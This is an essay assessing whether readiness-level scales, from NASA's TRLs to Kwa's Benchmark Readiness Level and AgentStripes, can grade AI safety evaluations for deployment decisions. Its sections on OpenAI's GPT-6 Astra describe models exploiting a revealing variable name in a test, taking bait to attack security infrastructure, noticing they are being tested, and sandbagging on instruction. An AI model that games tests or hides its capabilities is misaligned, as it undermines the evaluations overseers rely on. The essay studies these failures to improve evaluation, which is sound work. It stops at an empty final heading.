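# Can Readiness Levels Show When an AI Safety Evaluation Is Fit for Deployment Decisions?

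## Safety evaluations, deployment decisions and the nine readiness levels

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release and rely on the results to make deployment decisions, which are decisions about whether to release a model or use it internally, and with which safeguards.

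Technology readiness levels (TRLs) grade how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment with a record of successful use. The scale began at NASA in the 1970s. Some AI researchers would like something similar for safety evaluations, and Thomas Kwa's proposal for a *Benchmark Readiness Level* adopts the nine steps. An executive who has to approve a release cannot audit every test behind it, so a single number for each test would be a great help if it really measured how far to trust that test.

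### What a safety evaluation measures

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines these tests as measuring "capabilities or behaviors". A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get it to, while a behavior test measures the model's tendencies (also called propensities), meaning what it does when nobody has asked for the harmful thing.

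OpenAI ran both kinds on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. To test capability, it used ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models.) *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100%. To test tendency, staff took the hardest tasks from another hacking benchmark and placed bait around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra took it in none. The two Astra results are compatible because the first shows that it can break in, while the second shows only that it did not do so under those conditions.

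A capability test usually errs by failing to draw out everything the model can do, which is why developers treat a low score as a lower bound. A tendency test errs when the staged situation differs from real use in ways that affect the model's behaviour. Policy puts more weight on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to define risk tiers by what models can do and allows, but does not require, them to add tendencies.

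Safety evaluations include red-teaming and uplift studies as well as benchmarks. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards, as an attacker would. An uplift study measures the difference in results between people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of what a model outputs from tests of what people manage to do with it. Its most important point here is that nearly all of these measures are proxies; for example, nobody makes a weapon to check a bioweapons evaluation.

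The instrument is everything that produces the score: the tasks, the test environment, the prompting method, and the scorer, meaning the judge, rubric and cut-off that turn a response into a number. Any of these parts can spoil a result, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, contains unusually many examples.

- The tasks: in one ExploitBench problem Astra failed to exploit the flaw in front of it, recalled a different published flaw from memory, and got in that way. OpenAI suspected that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the perfect score, and built a second benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.
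- The environment: a protein test offered five candidate molecules of which exactly one would bind to its target, and the instructions did not give that number. A variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. Some interim versions of the model worked out the rest.
- The scorer: the public grader for a benchmark of software flaws could not reliably trace an attack to its cause, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to audit the model's work.

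Prompting causes a subtler problem, because a simple count of correct answers does not distinguish a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions from one that does not know the answers.

### From a score to a release

OpenAI used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to turn Astra's scores into a decision. It applied version 2, from April 2025, to Astra in September 2026, although it had promised a revision the month before in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

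The company starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and uses it to write a threshold in words. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

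No one can run those sentences as a test, so staff pick automated evaluations as stand-ins and set an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score at which the model may have crossed the actual threshold. The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the actual threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, a second report describes the safeguards and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

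For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, select all true statements | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, published protocols, short answers | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
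| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished protocols, short answers | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the thresholds come from the 80th-percentile score of human experts who took the same test. The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

In the third row, the model's responses are the same in both columns, but one score is well below the threshold and the other well above it. On a 60-question test, the gap is equivalent to 16 questions, which Astra refused or answered only in part. OpenAI counts these as successes to get a conservative upper bound. That is sensible for a safety test, since a refusal is poor evidence of ignorance and an attacker may find a way round it. But it means the scoring rule determined which side of the threshold this result fell on.

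Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and two without it. The framework does not specify how many a model must exceed to be rated High, and relies instead on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, while noting that two of the three tests above threshold may no longer be useful and that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. None of the four harder tests aimed at the Critical threshold indicated that Astra had reached it. A High rating commits OpenAI to putting protections against misuse in place before an external release and to tightening security around the model itself.

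A worrying score usually leads to safeguards and only sometimes to a delay. Astra's hacking results, which put the model at Critical for cybersecurity, led to both. OpenAI says it held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It then planned to restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

Other developers use much the same process with different terms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", "early warning evaluations" that test for them, and alert thresholds that a model should trip before it reaches a critical level. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan usually consists of mitigations, but staff may move the alert threshold instead if they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the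 critical level. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025.

In every version, someone has to argue from a model's score to whether it meets the threshold, because the score alone cannot settle that. Astra answered about half of a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, but the threshold concerns whether a novice could build a weapon with its help. A grade for evaluations would be most useful to the decision-maker if it reflected how good the argument connecting the two is.

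### The nine levels

NASA's TRL scale is as follows. A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts that shows they work together but does not resemble the finished product.

| TRL | What the engineers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works (proof of concept) |
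| 4 | Validated a component or breadboard in the laboratory |
| 5 | Validated a component or breadboard in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system or subsystem in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight through test and demonstration |
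| 9 | Flown the actual system successfully on missions |

In the middle of the scale, most of the judgement lies in deciding what counts as a "relevant environment", which means test conditions that reproduce the important stresses of actual use. For example, a bearing for one of the spinning wheels that turn a satellite may run for months on a workbench, which is a laboratory result and supports a 4. But the launch shakes the bearing violently, and in orbit ordinary oil evaporates into the vacuum and the metal swells and shrinks as the satellite passes in and out of sunlight. Engineers can reproduce those stresses on the ground with a vibration table and a vacuum chamber fitted with heaters and coolers, and success there supports a 5 or a 6. They can leave out sunlight falling on a solar panel because they know how bearings fail, and that sunlight doesn't affect them. The grade applies to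 a particular use, so the same bearing would have to earn it again for a lander on Venus, where the stresses are heat and pressure.

### Words for the quality of a test

Psychologists and educational testers worked out most of this vocabulary long before there were language models to examine.

A construct is the attribute a tester wants to measure. For the 60-question test above, it is the practical laboratory know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. The protein test lost some construct validity because a model could gain an advantage from the revealing variable name. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts the later outcome that matters. The biology tests would have predictive validity if models with higher scores also helped novices get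 further through real procedures in a controlled trial. Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements or between assessors, as when two virologists mark the same short answers separately and agree. A highly reliable test can still consistently measure the wrong thing.

Fast-improving models create further problems for evaluations. Saturation occurs when nearly all models score near the limit of a test, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that the company in the scenario looks invented, and then behave well. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell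 from 84.8% to 68.9%. The drop is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but it doesn't show whether the model ever does so without being told to.

### A product to use and a result to believe

A TRL grades technology that people will use. If the bearing's grade was too generous, the wheel seizes, the satellite drifts off target, and the operators find out. A grade for a safety evaluation would apply to a test whose result people will believe, and a faulty test still returns a number, with no comparable failure to alert them. If OpenAI had counted refusals as failures, the tacit-knowledge test would have run just as smoothly and put Astra comfortably under the threshold. The question is whether a staged grade that engineers devised for equipment can show that an evaluation is good enough for the decision that depends on it.

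Much of the difficulty sits in the word "mature", which can mean at least three things when people apply it to a test.

Readiness can mean that an evaluation is well built. TroubleshootingBench is an example. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, independent experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more scientists took the test to provide a human baseline. Despite this careful work, OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it suspects that saturation is near.

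Readiness can mean wide use. When many laboratories run the same benchmark, their scores become comparable and outsiders can look for its faults. But developers start to train towards a well-known test, as CSET warns, and its questions may end up in the next model's training data.

Readiness can also mean that a test is valid for a given decision, so the same test can be ready for one decision and not for another. If a company is deciding whether to add safeguards as a precaution, Astra's 90% on tacit knowledge is usable evidence. An upper bound errs on the side of more protection, and it hardly matters that the test is close to its ceiling. If the company wants to know whether its new model knows more than the last one, the same 90% is nearly useless because it mixes knowledge with refusals. OpenAI itself attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training.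 A grade for the test alone would have to be the same for both decisions.

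## Readiness scales proposed for AI benchmarks and AI systems

In a short post, *Benchmark Readiness Level*, Kwa, an engineer at METR, suggested grading properties of AI, such as skill at hacking, by how well anyone can measure them. Kwa ended the post by asking readers whether the idea was "doomed". A benchmark readiness level (BRL) of 4 for hacking means that a hacking benchmark exists but may not test quite the right skills.

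| BRL | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explained in theory why the property matters for existential risk |
| 2 | Defined it in measurable terms, for today's leading models and for superintelligent ones |
| 3 | Observed the behaviour, or all its parts, in artificial settings, with rough measurements that may have large flaws |
| 4 | Built a benchmark, possibly for different core skills from the ones that matter |
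| 5 | Built a benchmark that measures roughly the right thing, leaves room for superhuman scores and has a documented, reproducible method |
| 6 | Reached "production quality": high validity, every sub-capability covered, results from many leading models, and red-teaming to find faults in validity |
| 7 | Checked scores extensively against downstream properties, and made reasonable attempts to catch models manipulating them |
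| 8 | (no definition) |
| 9 | Shown high validity in real-world settings, and accuracy even for a superintelligence that may be deceptive |

Kwa places a few real cases on the scale. "Adversarial competence", which the post lists under the risk of a model escaping, is at level 1. Misaligned goals and AI's acceleration of AI research are at level 2. Hacking is at level 4, based on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Software skill is at level 5, based on HCAST++, apparently an extension of METR's HCAST collection of software tasks. Knowledge is at level 7, based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, provided testers also fine-tune the model. Kwa gives no examples for levels 8 and 9.

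Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, is used here to detect sandbagging. If a model is hiding what it knows, a little training on correct answers should restore its score much faster than it could learn the same material from scratch.

However, if the levels are cumulative, it is hard to see how MMLU reaches level 7. Levels 5 and 6 already require a superhuman range, and leading models' scores had clustered near the top of MMLU by 2024. MMLU seems to have been placed at level 7 almost entirely because of the sandbagging check, which suggests that Kwa has combined several separate scales into one.

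Up to level 4, a grade mostly records what people have done, and outsiders can check it: either a hacking benchmark exists or it doesn't. From level 5 the grade asserts construct validity, which somebody has to argue for. At level 7 Kwa adds the claim that a score holds up when the model is trying to distort it. (Researchers have already measured how often models notice that they are in a test, so the worry is not far-fetched.)

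Using a single number for all of this causes problems when a decision depends on it. If a company's model scores high on a hacking test and the company adds safeguards, it has little reason to worry about sandbagging, which only lowers scores. A BRL 5 test might be good enough for that company. But a company that wants to release a model without safeguards because it scored low needs to know that the model didn't sandbag, and the same test could be nearly useless for that purpose.

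Kwa wants to grade tendencies on the same scale as capabilities, which raises another problem. Fine-tuning can draw out an ability that a model is hiding, but if testers train a model to misbehave, they change the tendency they meant to measure. The MMLU check has no obvious equivalent for misaligned goals, and Kwa's definitions don't provide one.

### Grading the system instead of the test

Other scales grade a technology, as NASA's does, and treat test results as evidence about it. Their designers had to decide some matters that Kwa leaves open, such as how to handle missing evidence and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

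Readiness scales for machine learning engineering came first. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) already includes the rule that a system is only as ready as its least ready part, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) built a full engineering process around that rule in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. They use ten levels, from 0 for first principles to 9 for a deployed system. A panel has to approve each step up, and it widens as the work gets closer to users. At level 0 it is just the head of the lab, and by level 3 it includes engineers from outside the research team. The data also has to become more realistic. Synthetic data is enough at level 1, while level 4 requires real data from the intended use. Projects can also move back down, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback, and their standard process includes one from level 9 to level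 4.

A grade like this measures closeness to use, not quality. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 medical review, two reviewers graded studies on a machine-learning version of the scale, and the review describes the resulting levels as independent of scientific quality. A careful laboratory study can sit several levels below a routine hospital product that contributed no new knowledge.

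Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged the machine-learning levels with two other frameworks into a nine-level Unified AI Readiness Level. They then had a panel of language models assign it from a written description of a project. One model looks for the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked: public benchmarks support a 3, real data from the target use a 5, and a pilot in the field a 7. Six more models each look for one kind of weakness, such as unclear legal rights to the data, and can impose a cap. Ordinary code then takes the minimum:

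level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level that the setting supports. Each c is 9 if the model found no problem in its area, and 6 or 4 if it found one. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a project in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A "chief expert", also a language model, reviews the result and may lower it but never raise it. Vasquez and colleagues chose this design because a single model that judges everything at once tends to discount a defect when it sees an impressive result.

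The panel of models graded ten graduate theses, none of which had a grade from human experts to compare against. A single model gave a thesis on detecting tomatoes a 5, but the panel gave it a 4 because the model responsible for data quality noticed the student's admission that the real validation data were unbalanced. The panel catches things that a single reader misses, but it penalises only weaknesses that the text mentions. If the student had not mentioned the unbalanced data, the panel would have given the thesis a 5 too. Safety evaluations would need the opposite rule, because under this one a developer who never checked for sandbagging would lose nothing by leaving the subject out.

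*Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) also uses the minimum rule, in a nine-level scale for prompts, the written instructions that companies give a model. Levels 1 to 3 cover intent and a first trial, 4 to 6 cover testing and hardening, and 7 to 9 cover security, integration and monitored use. Guinard scores a prompt out of 100 on five dimensions, and each level has a threshold for the overall score and a minimum for every dimension. In the worked example, a prompt that scores 62 for compliance and safety qualifies for level 4, where the minimum is 60. With a score below 60 on that dimension, it would not qualify for level 4 regardless of its other scores.

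That logic is sensible, but little evidence supports the numbers yet. Guinard reports no trial of the scale and leaves open how to set the thresholds. The red-teaming that would justify a safety score doesn't appear until level 7, so it is unclear what the 62 in the example would be based on.

### AgentStripes: grading the evidence separately

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully worked out of these scales, and its stated uses are the most modest. It grades one released version of an AI agent (a model that calls tools and acts in a loop) from 0 to 7 "stripes". Assessors rate 40 engineering capabilities from 0 to 3, for example whether a run can go on forever or whether the agent waits for approval before it does something drastic. They separately record the basis for their ratings.

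| Evidence grade | Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere: assessors could not assess the capability | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 |
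| E5b | Tests by a party independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the credit. An excellent approval step that exists only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, about the same as an adequate one that assessors found in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47). The total is a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100, in which serious capabilities count for up to three times as much as minor ones. Every 12.5 points adds a stripe.

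Naik and colleagues rightly don't rely on that average alone, because an agent could score many points for tidy documentation and automated tests while running whatever code it writes directly on the user's machine. They add a safety gate with six capabilities, including limits on runs, control over consequential actions, protection of passwords and keys, and isolation of any code the agent generates and runs. A rating below 2 on any applicable capability holds the agent at one stripe, whatever its other ratings.

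Under a separate gate, any rating above two stripes requires the safety behaviours to appear in actual runs, since reading a safeguard does not show that it works. For example, to show that an agent resists instructions hidden in web pages or emails, the tests must include at least twenty attacks that the developer has not seen, each repeated at least five times, and the agent must pass every run. The seventh stripe requires independent testing of every safety behaviour.

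Naik and colleagues describe the safety gate as "not a safety judgement of a deployment". They argue that a deployment needs its own hazard analysis because the gate assumes one fixed kind of setting. They say no evidence supports using a level to accept an agent for deployment, certify it or predict incidents, so they rule out those uses. A level also lapses with the next release, and anyone reusing one older than twelve months must reassess it.

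A separate evidence grade and an expiry rule could also improve Kwa's scale. A benchmark could be rated BRL 6 for "high validity" based on either a paragraph in the developer's own paper or an outside team's attempt to break it. An evidence grade could let decision-makers tell those cases apart. The expiry rule matters even more for tests than for agents, because a benchmark can saturate or leak into training data even if its questions never change.

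### Whether assessors give the same grade

Naik and colleagues found no comparable maturity or readiness model for agents that reported agreement on its levels, so they measured agreement on theirs. They had three language models judge 30 public agents written in Python, using up to 90,000 characters of code and documentation for each. They used no evidence from running the agents, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other twelve had no definite level because the judges had not received the files they needed.

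A new panel then judged the same bundles, and 27 of 30 levels matched. But Naik and colleagues also compared the levels two panels had given 22 agents, in most cases using different bundles, and only 11 matched. Cohen's kappa for these agents was 0.09, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Individual ratings still agreed well when the bundles differed, but the levels did not, because one panel could rate capabilities for which the other had no evidence. The usual agreement statistic excludes these cases, even though a single missing file can lower an agent's level. Reporting only the agreement between ratings would have made the levels look much more consistent than they were.

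Even the figure of 27 out of 30 probably makes the method look better than it is. The judges were all Anthropic's Claude models, so they are likely to share blind spots, and no human rated anything. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing results, which changed the number of agents at zero, one and two stripes from 0, 26 and 4 to 9, 20 and 1. Most of that change came from a new rule for missing evidence. Relaxing the safety gate by one rating point would change 13 of the 30 levels, whereas changing the weights and credits has little effect. The levels therefore depend mainly on where the designers set the gates, which they decided by judgement.

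RAIL offers cruder evidence, from a single language model that graded ten theses on two scales. It gave the tomato thesis a 4 on the original NASA scale and a 7 on a European adaptation for AI. Its averages across all ten theses were 4.7 and 6.2. Vasquez and colleagues also describe an assistant by Betancourt and colleagues that estimated readiness levels for eight real prototypes. It matched the experts on four and came within one level on three more. An error of one level may be harmless in a survey of a funding portfolio, but it can change the decision under a rule such as "nothing below BRL 6".

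### What staged grades are good for

Some arguments for staged grades still hold because they need only a rough ordering. The most common is that levels give people a shared language. Lavin and colleagues call their levels a "lingua franca" for teams that otherwise misunderstand each other, and Guinard credits NASA's scale with replacing subjective claims with explicit levels that engineers, managers and regulators can all discuss.

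Readiness scales need a shared vocabulary, but so far each group has coined its own. Vasquez and colleagues abbreviate their scale to AIRL, as did Browne and colleagues, who interviewed defence experts and built a different AI Readiness Level around factors such as governance and data. Vasquez and colleagues report that Browne's group found commercial systems at TRL 9 that scored as low as 1 on Browne's scale. Someone who hears that a product is "at level 9" therefore learns very little unless they know which scale was used.

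A better argument, and I think the best one for Kwa's scale in particular, is that a table of grades lets readers see what is missing.

 

Kwa's draft list of properties includes software skill, persuasion, secret collusion between models and the ability to escape. Grading each entry would show readers that there is a benchmark for hacking but only an argument for why adversarial competence matters. System cards list the tests that a company ran, so they leave out dangers that nobody can measure. The examples at levels 8 and 9 are blank, which suggests that Kwa knows of no test that would hold up against a deceptive superintelligence.

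Funders can use gaps of that kind to decide where to spend. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has built this into its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, which grades agents from 0 to 5 on one task at a time, such as booking flights. Level 0 uses ordinary research benchmarks, which MLCommons considers unreliable for real-world decisions. If agents do well on those, the consortium invests in a more reliable test of whether they can do the task, and then in tests of whether they stay within the task, protect confidential information and resist attack. In its illustrative table, an invented product called InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark and 54% on the more reliable test, and does not advance further. Some prioritizing of this kind is hard to avoid because there are thousands of possible tasks.

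A good test for a dangerous capability has to exist before the capability does. MLCommons instead waits for capability before investing in the harder tests, which is reasonable for a task like booking flights.

Stages can also accommodate early work that does not overstate its results. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) allows researchers without access to patients to use simulated ones, as long as they match their claims to the maturity of the system. The evidence it recommends also depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that assesses patients should agree with established clinical constructs, and a tool that treats them should show benefit, ideally in a prospective or randomised trial. This partly answers the objection that one grade cannot suit two decisions, because a grade could be tied to a stated use of a test, as a TRL is tied to a stated use of a technology.

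Finally, a scale lets people set requirements before they know who will meet them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put in place its ASL-3 protections, a tier of safeguards for more dangerous models. About a week earlier it had narrowed the tier's security requirement, which no longer covered theft of the model by employees with any access to the systems that process its weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, objected that weakening a requirement at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". A published scale wouldn't have stopped Anthropic, but it does make late changes easier to spot.

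Chris Painter of METR argues in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, that a company gets a roadmap of what it has to build and by when if it commits to having certain protections by the time a model reaches a certain capability, and to halting further development otherwise. The same approach could work for the tests themselves. OpenAI set its thresholds for Astra's biology scores in advance, but voiced its doubts about two of the tests only after it had the results. If it had agreed on a minimum grade for the tests beforehand, it would have had to judge them before it knew the scores.

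## Historical documents: how the readiness scale spread and changed

NASA set minimum grades of this kind for its own technology because its researchers kept developing things that its missions never used. Later users copied the levels much more closely than they copied the minimums.

### Researchers and mission planners

In the 1960s NASA held a flight readiness review before every launch to check that the vehicle was fit to fly. In 1969, while planning space stations to follow Apollo, the agency's planners suggested a technology readiness review to assess whether anyone could build the proposed vehicle. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the idea from there through four decades of policy documents.

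John Mankins, the NASA manager who later extended the scale, described its origins in a March 2026 podcast interview, Lab to Market Leadership's *From NASA to Startups*. After Congress cut the space budget in the early 1970s, government and industry held workshops on how to revive space technology, and graded the technology on ten "state of the art" levels. Stan Sadin, at NASA headquarters, thought ten was too many. He borrowed the word "readiness" from the reviews and cut the scale to six levels and then seven. Mankins was in college at the time, so this part of his account is probably second-hand, but NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* also credits Sadin, and gives the year as 1974. Mankins acknowledges that the levels were partly a sales pitch, and that Sadin used them in large documents meant to persuade decision-makers to spend more on space technology.

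The formal definitions came much later, in Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen's *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, a 1988 conference paper that a journal published in 1989. Héder's summary explains the problem they wanted to solve. Apollo and the early planetary probes had left NASA with a large stock of new technology, and research teams were trying out more. Mission managers in the 1970s wanted to use it, but too often the handover failed and the new concept went unused. Researchers and managers had only four loose categories for describing progress: basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration. A researcher could sincerely call something demonstrated when a planner whose mission depended on it would have wanted much more proof.

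NASA's managers compared successful handovers with failed ones. In the successful cases, the researchers had kept working on the technology until it was close to flight readiness. This doesn't prove that the extra testing caused the handovers to succeed, since a project with an eager customer may also have found it easier to get money for tests. Still, the comparison let both sides agree in advance on how far the research had to go before a mission would take the technology.

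### A different requirement for each component

Héder reports that Sadin and his co-authors used a separate idea, technology flight readiness, for the level at which a mission could accept a component, and that this level varied with the type of component. A mission could accept electronics at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment. Propulsion needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7, which meant a test in space. A vehicle was ready when each component had met the requirement for its own type.

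This rule gives different answers from the one Lavin and colleagues and several other designers of AI scales adopted, which grades a system at the level of its least ready part. Suppose one spacecraft has electronics at level 5 and an engine at level 7, and another has the reverse. The least-ready-part rule grades both at 5, but under NASA's requirements only the first is ready to fly.

Héder doesn't explain why the requirements differed, but two examples in Mankins's 1995 white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels*, suggest a reason. Engineers can test a new solar panel on the ground, in a vacuum chamber with an artificial sun. But a radiator that sheds heat through a spray of liquid droplets depends on a combination of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature that is only available in space. Mankins also keeps some of the old discretion, writing that a level 7 test would normally happen only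 for technology that is critical to the mission and relatively risky.

Héder also argues that NASA handed technology over at level 7, and that handing it over any earlier goes against everything the agency had learned. The evidence for a single handover point is weaker than this claim implies. According to NASA's *Integrated Technology Plan for the Civil Space Program* (1991), research typically aimed for level 5. The offices that ran flight programmes then developed selected subsystems further, mainly the riskier ones, before a project began. Aeronautics had no firm rule for when work should move from fundamental research to systems research, though it generally moved at level 3 or 4. This variation supports Héder's more important point, because it means that the level NASA asked for depended on what was being handed over and who would finish it.

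The 1989 scheme also eased the handover by deliberately having two kinds of programme overlap at levels 3 and 4. Basic research programmes covered levels 1 to 4, and more focused programmes covered levels 3 to 7.

### From one agency to an international standard

Mankins added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, largely for political reasons. Flight planners in Alabama and Houston had started to talk about their own flight readiness scale, which would have taken over the higher levels and left the technologists with the lower ones. Mankins extended the existing scale to cover working systems so that NASA would have one scale instead of two. He now calls this a "defensive measure", although he also thinks the flight planners were right that somebody needed to record whether a technology had worked in use.

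The 1991 plan already lists all nine levels. In the 1995 white paper, Mankins added an explanation of each one, with examples and a rough cost. Level 4 probably costs several times as much as level 3, level 5 several times as much as level 4, and level 8 is usually the most expensive. He also stated that an upgrade does not inherit the level of the system it improves, so a new engine for a launcher already in service has to start again at whatever level its own evidence supports. Mankins put the paper on the internet himself instead of publishing it in a journal. By his account, nobody at NASA knew enough about the internet at the time to object.

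Around 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invited him to explain the levels to 60 or 70 auditors who were investigating weapons programmes that ran late and over budget. In a 1999 audit, GAO attributed much of the trouble to immature technology, and the Pentagon endorsed the levels for major new programmes in 2001. By Héder's account, GAO wanted the Pentagon to refuse any technology below level 7 and to prefer 8 or 9. This kept NASA's idea of a required level but applied the same requirement to every technology, whether a radio or an engine.

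The scale was also harder to use at the Pentagon. At NASA it had mostly helped colleagues talk to each other, but the Pentagon used it to assess technology that contractors wanted to sell. The Pentagon wrote an assessment guide, and Héder notes that, like NASA, it came to use assessors from outside the team that had developed the technology.

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the levels in the mid-2000s. Its 2008 *TRL Handbook* follows NASA's definitions closely, even reusing the drawing of a thermometer marked with the levels, but adds an assessment procedure and advice on software. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, which gives three examples for every level and lists what an assessor should find documented. ESA now uses that standard instead of its own definitions. A later handbook from the European space standards body, ECSS (2017), links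 the levels to project phases and milestones.

NASA's own definitions became more detailed too. Later versions add exit criteria, including a documented definition of the relevant environment. The scale therefore grew more concrete within spaceflight for about 25 years, and the dilution that Héder describes happened when it spread beyond spaceflight.

### Horizon 2020

In 2011 an expert group on "key enabling technologies", such as photonics and nanotechnology, recommended that the European Union apply the scale to all the research it funds. The group's members came from large industries, many of which already used the levels in their work for ESA or the military. They worried that European research too rarely became European products. The EU took up the recommendation in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The programme's annex *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* defines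 each level in one line.

| Level | Sadin and colleagues | Mankins | ISO 16290 | Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Component or breadboard works in simulated or real space | Component or breadboard works in a relevant environment | Component's critical function works in a relevant environment | Technology works in a relevant environment (an industrial one for key enabling technologies) |
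| 7 | System is adequate in space | System prototype works in space | Model shows the performance needed for the operational environment | System prototype works in the operational environment |
| 9 | (no such level) | System has flown successful missions | System has flown successful missions | System has proved itself in the operational environment (for key enabling technologies, competitive manufacturing) |

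The scale's wording was general early on and didn't get much vaguer as it spread. NASA had replaced "simulated or real space" with "relevant environment" by 1991, and Mankins (2007), in *Technology Readiness Assessments*, describes the scale as "discipline-independent" from the start. Sadin had meant it to cover rockets, electronics and life support. But the EU dropped nearly everything that had come with the definitions, including the worked examples, expected costs, lists of evidence and the requirement set by someone who was going to use the result.

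Some calls for proposals mentioned levels, though the health chapter didn't use them. One call, on paper-based electronics, was for projects that would start at level 3 and aim for level 5, and the nanotechnology calls were for projects that would start at 4 or 5 and aim for 6. These levels set the boundaries of a grant, but they didn't specify who would take over the electronics at level 5 or what that person would need to know about them.

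Héder's main complaint is that nobody had written a guide for assigning levels outside space, weapons and, to some extent, software, so any assigned level could be disputed. In a funding competition, an applicant who needs to start at level 5 has an incentive to describe a good laboratory result as level 5, and a reviewer who disagrees has no criteria to cite. Héder predicts this kind of gaming but doesn't document a case of it.

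The objection that applies best to AI is that environments change. Space is much the same from one decade to the next, so a part that worked there will probably work there again. Héder contrasts this with SHA-1, an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of a digital message. Software relied on it widely, which would make it level 9. Then computing got cheaper, and by 2015 an attacker could expect to forge a fingerprint for about $100,000 of rented computer time. The algorithm hadn't changed, but it was no longer fit for use, and the scale has no level for that. Héder concludes that a readiness level for information technology is meaningful only if it specifies at least the environment and the date.

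Héder also thinks the EU misunderstood what usually happens to a technology as it moves up the scale. At Boeing, most projects reached level 6 before the company had committed 10% of the money, yet Horizon 2020 typically offered grants of one to two million euros to get from level 6 to level 9. The expert group hardly considered that technologies might fail, and at one point described the return on investment as guaranteed. If 5% of ideas drop out at each of the eight steps, 66% get from level 1 to level 9, but if 20% drop out at each step, only 17% do.

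### Evidence since 2017

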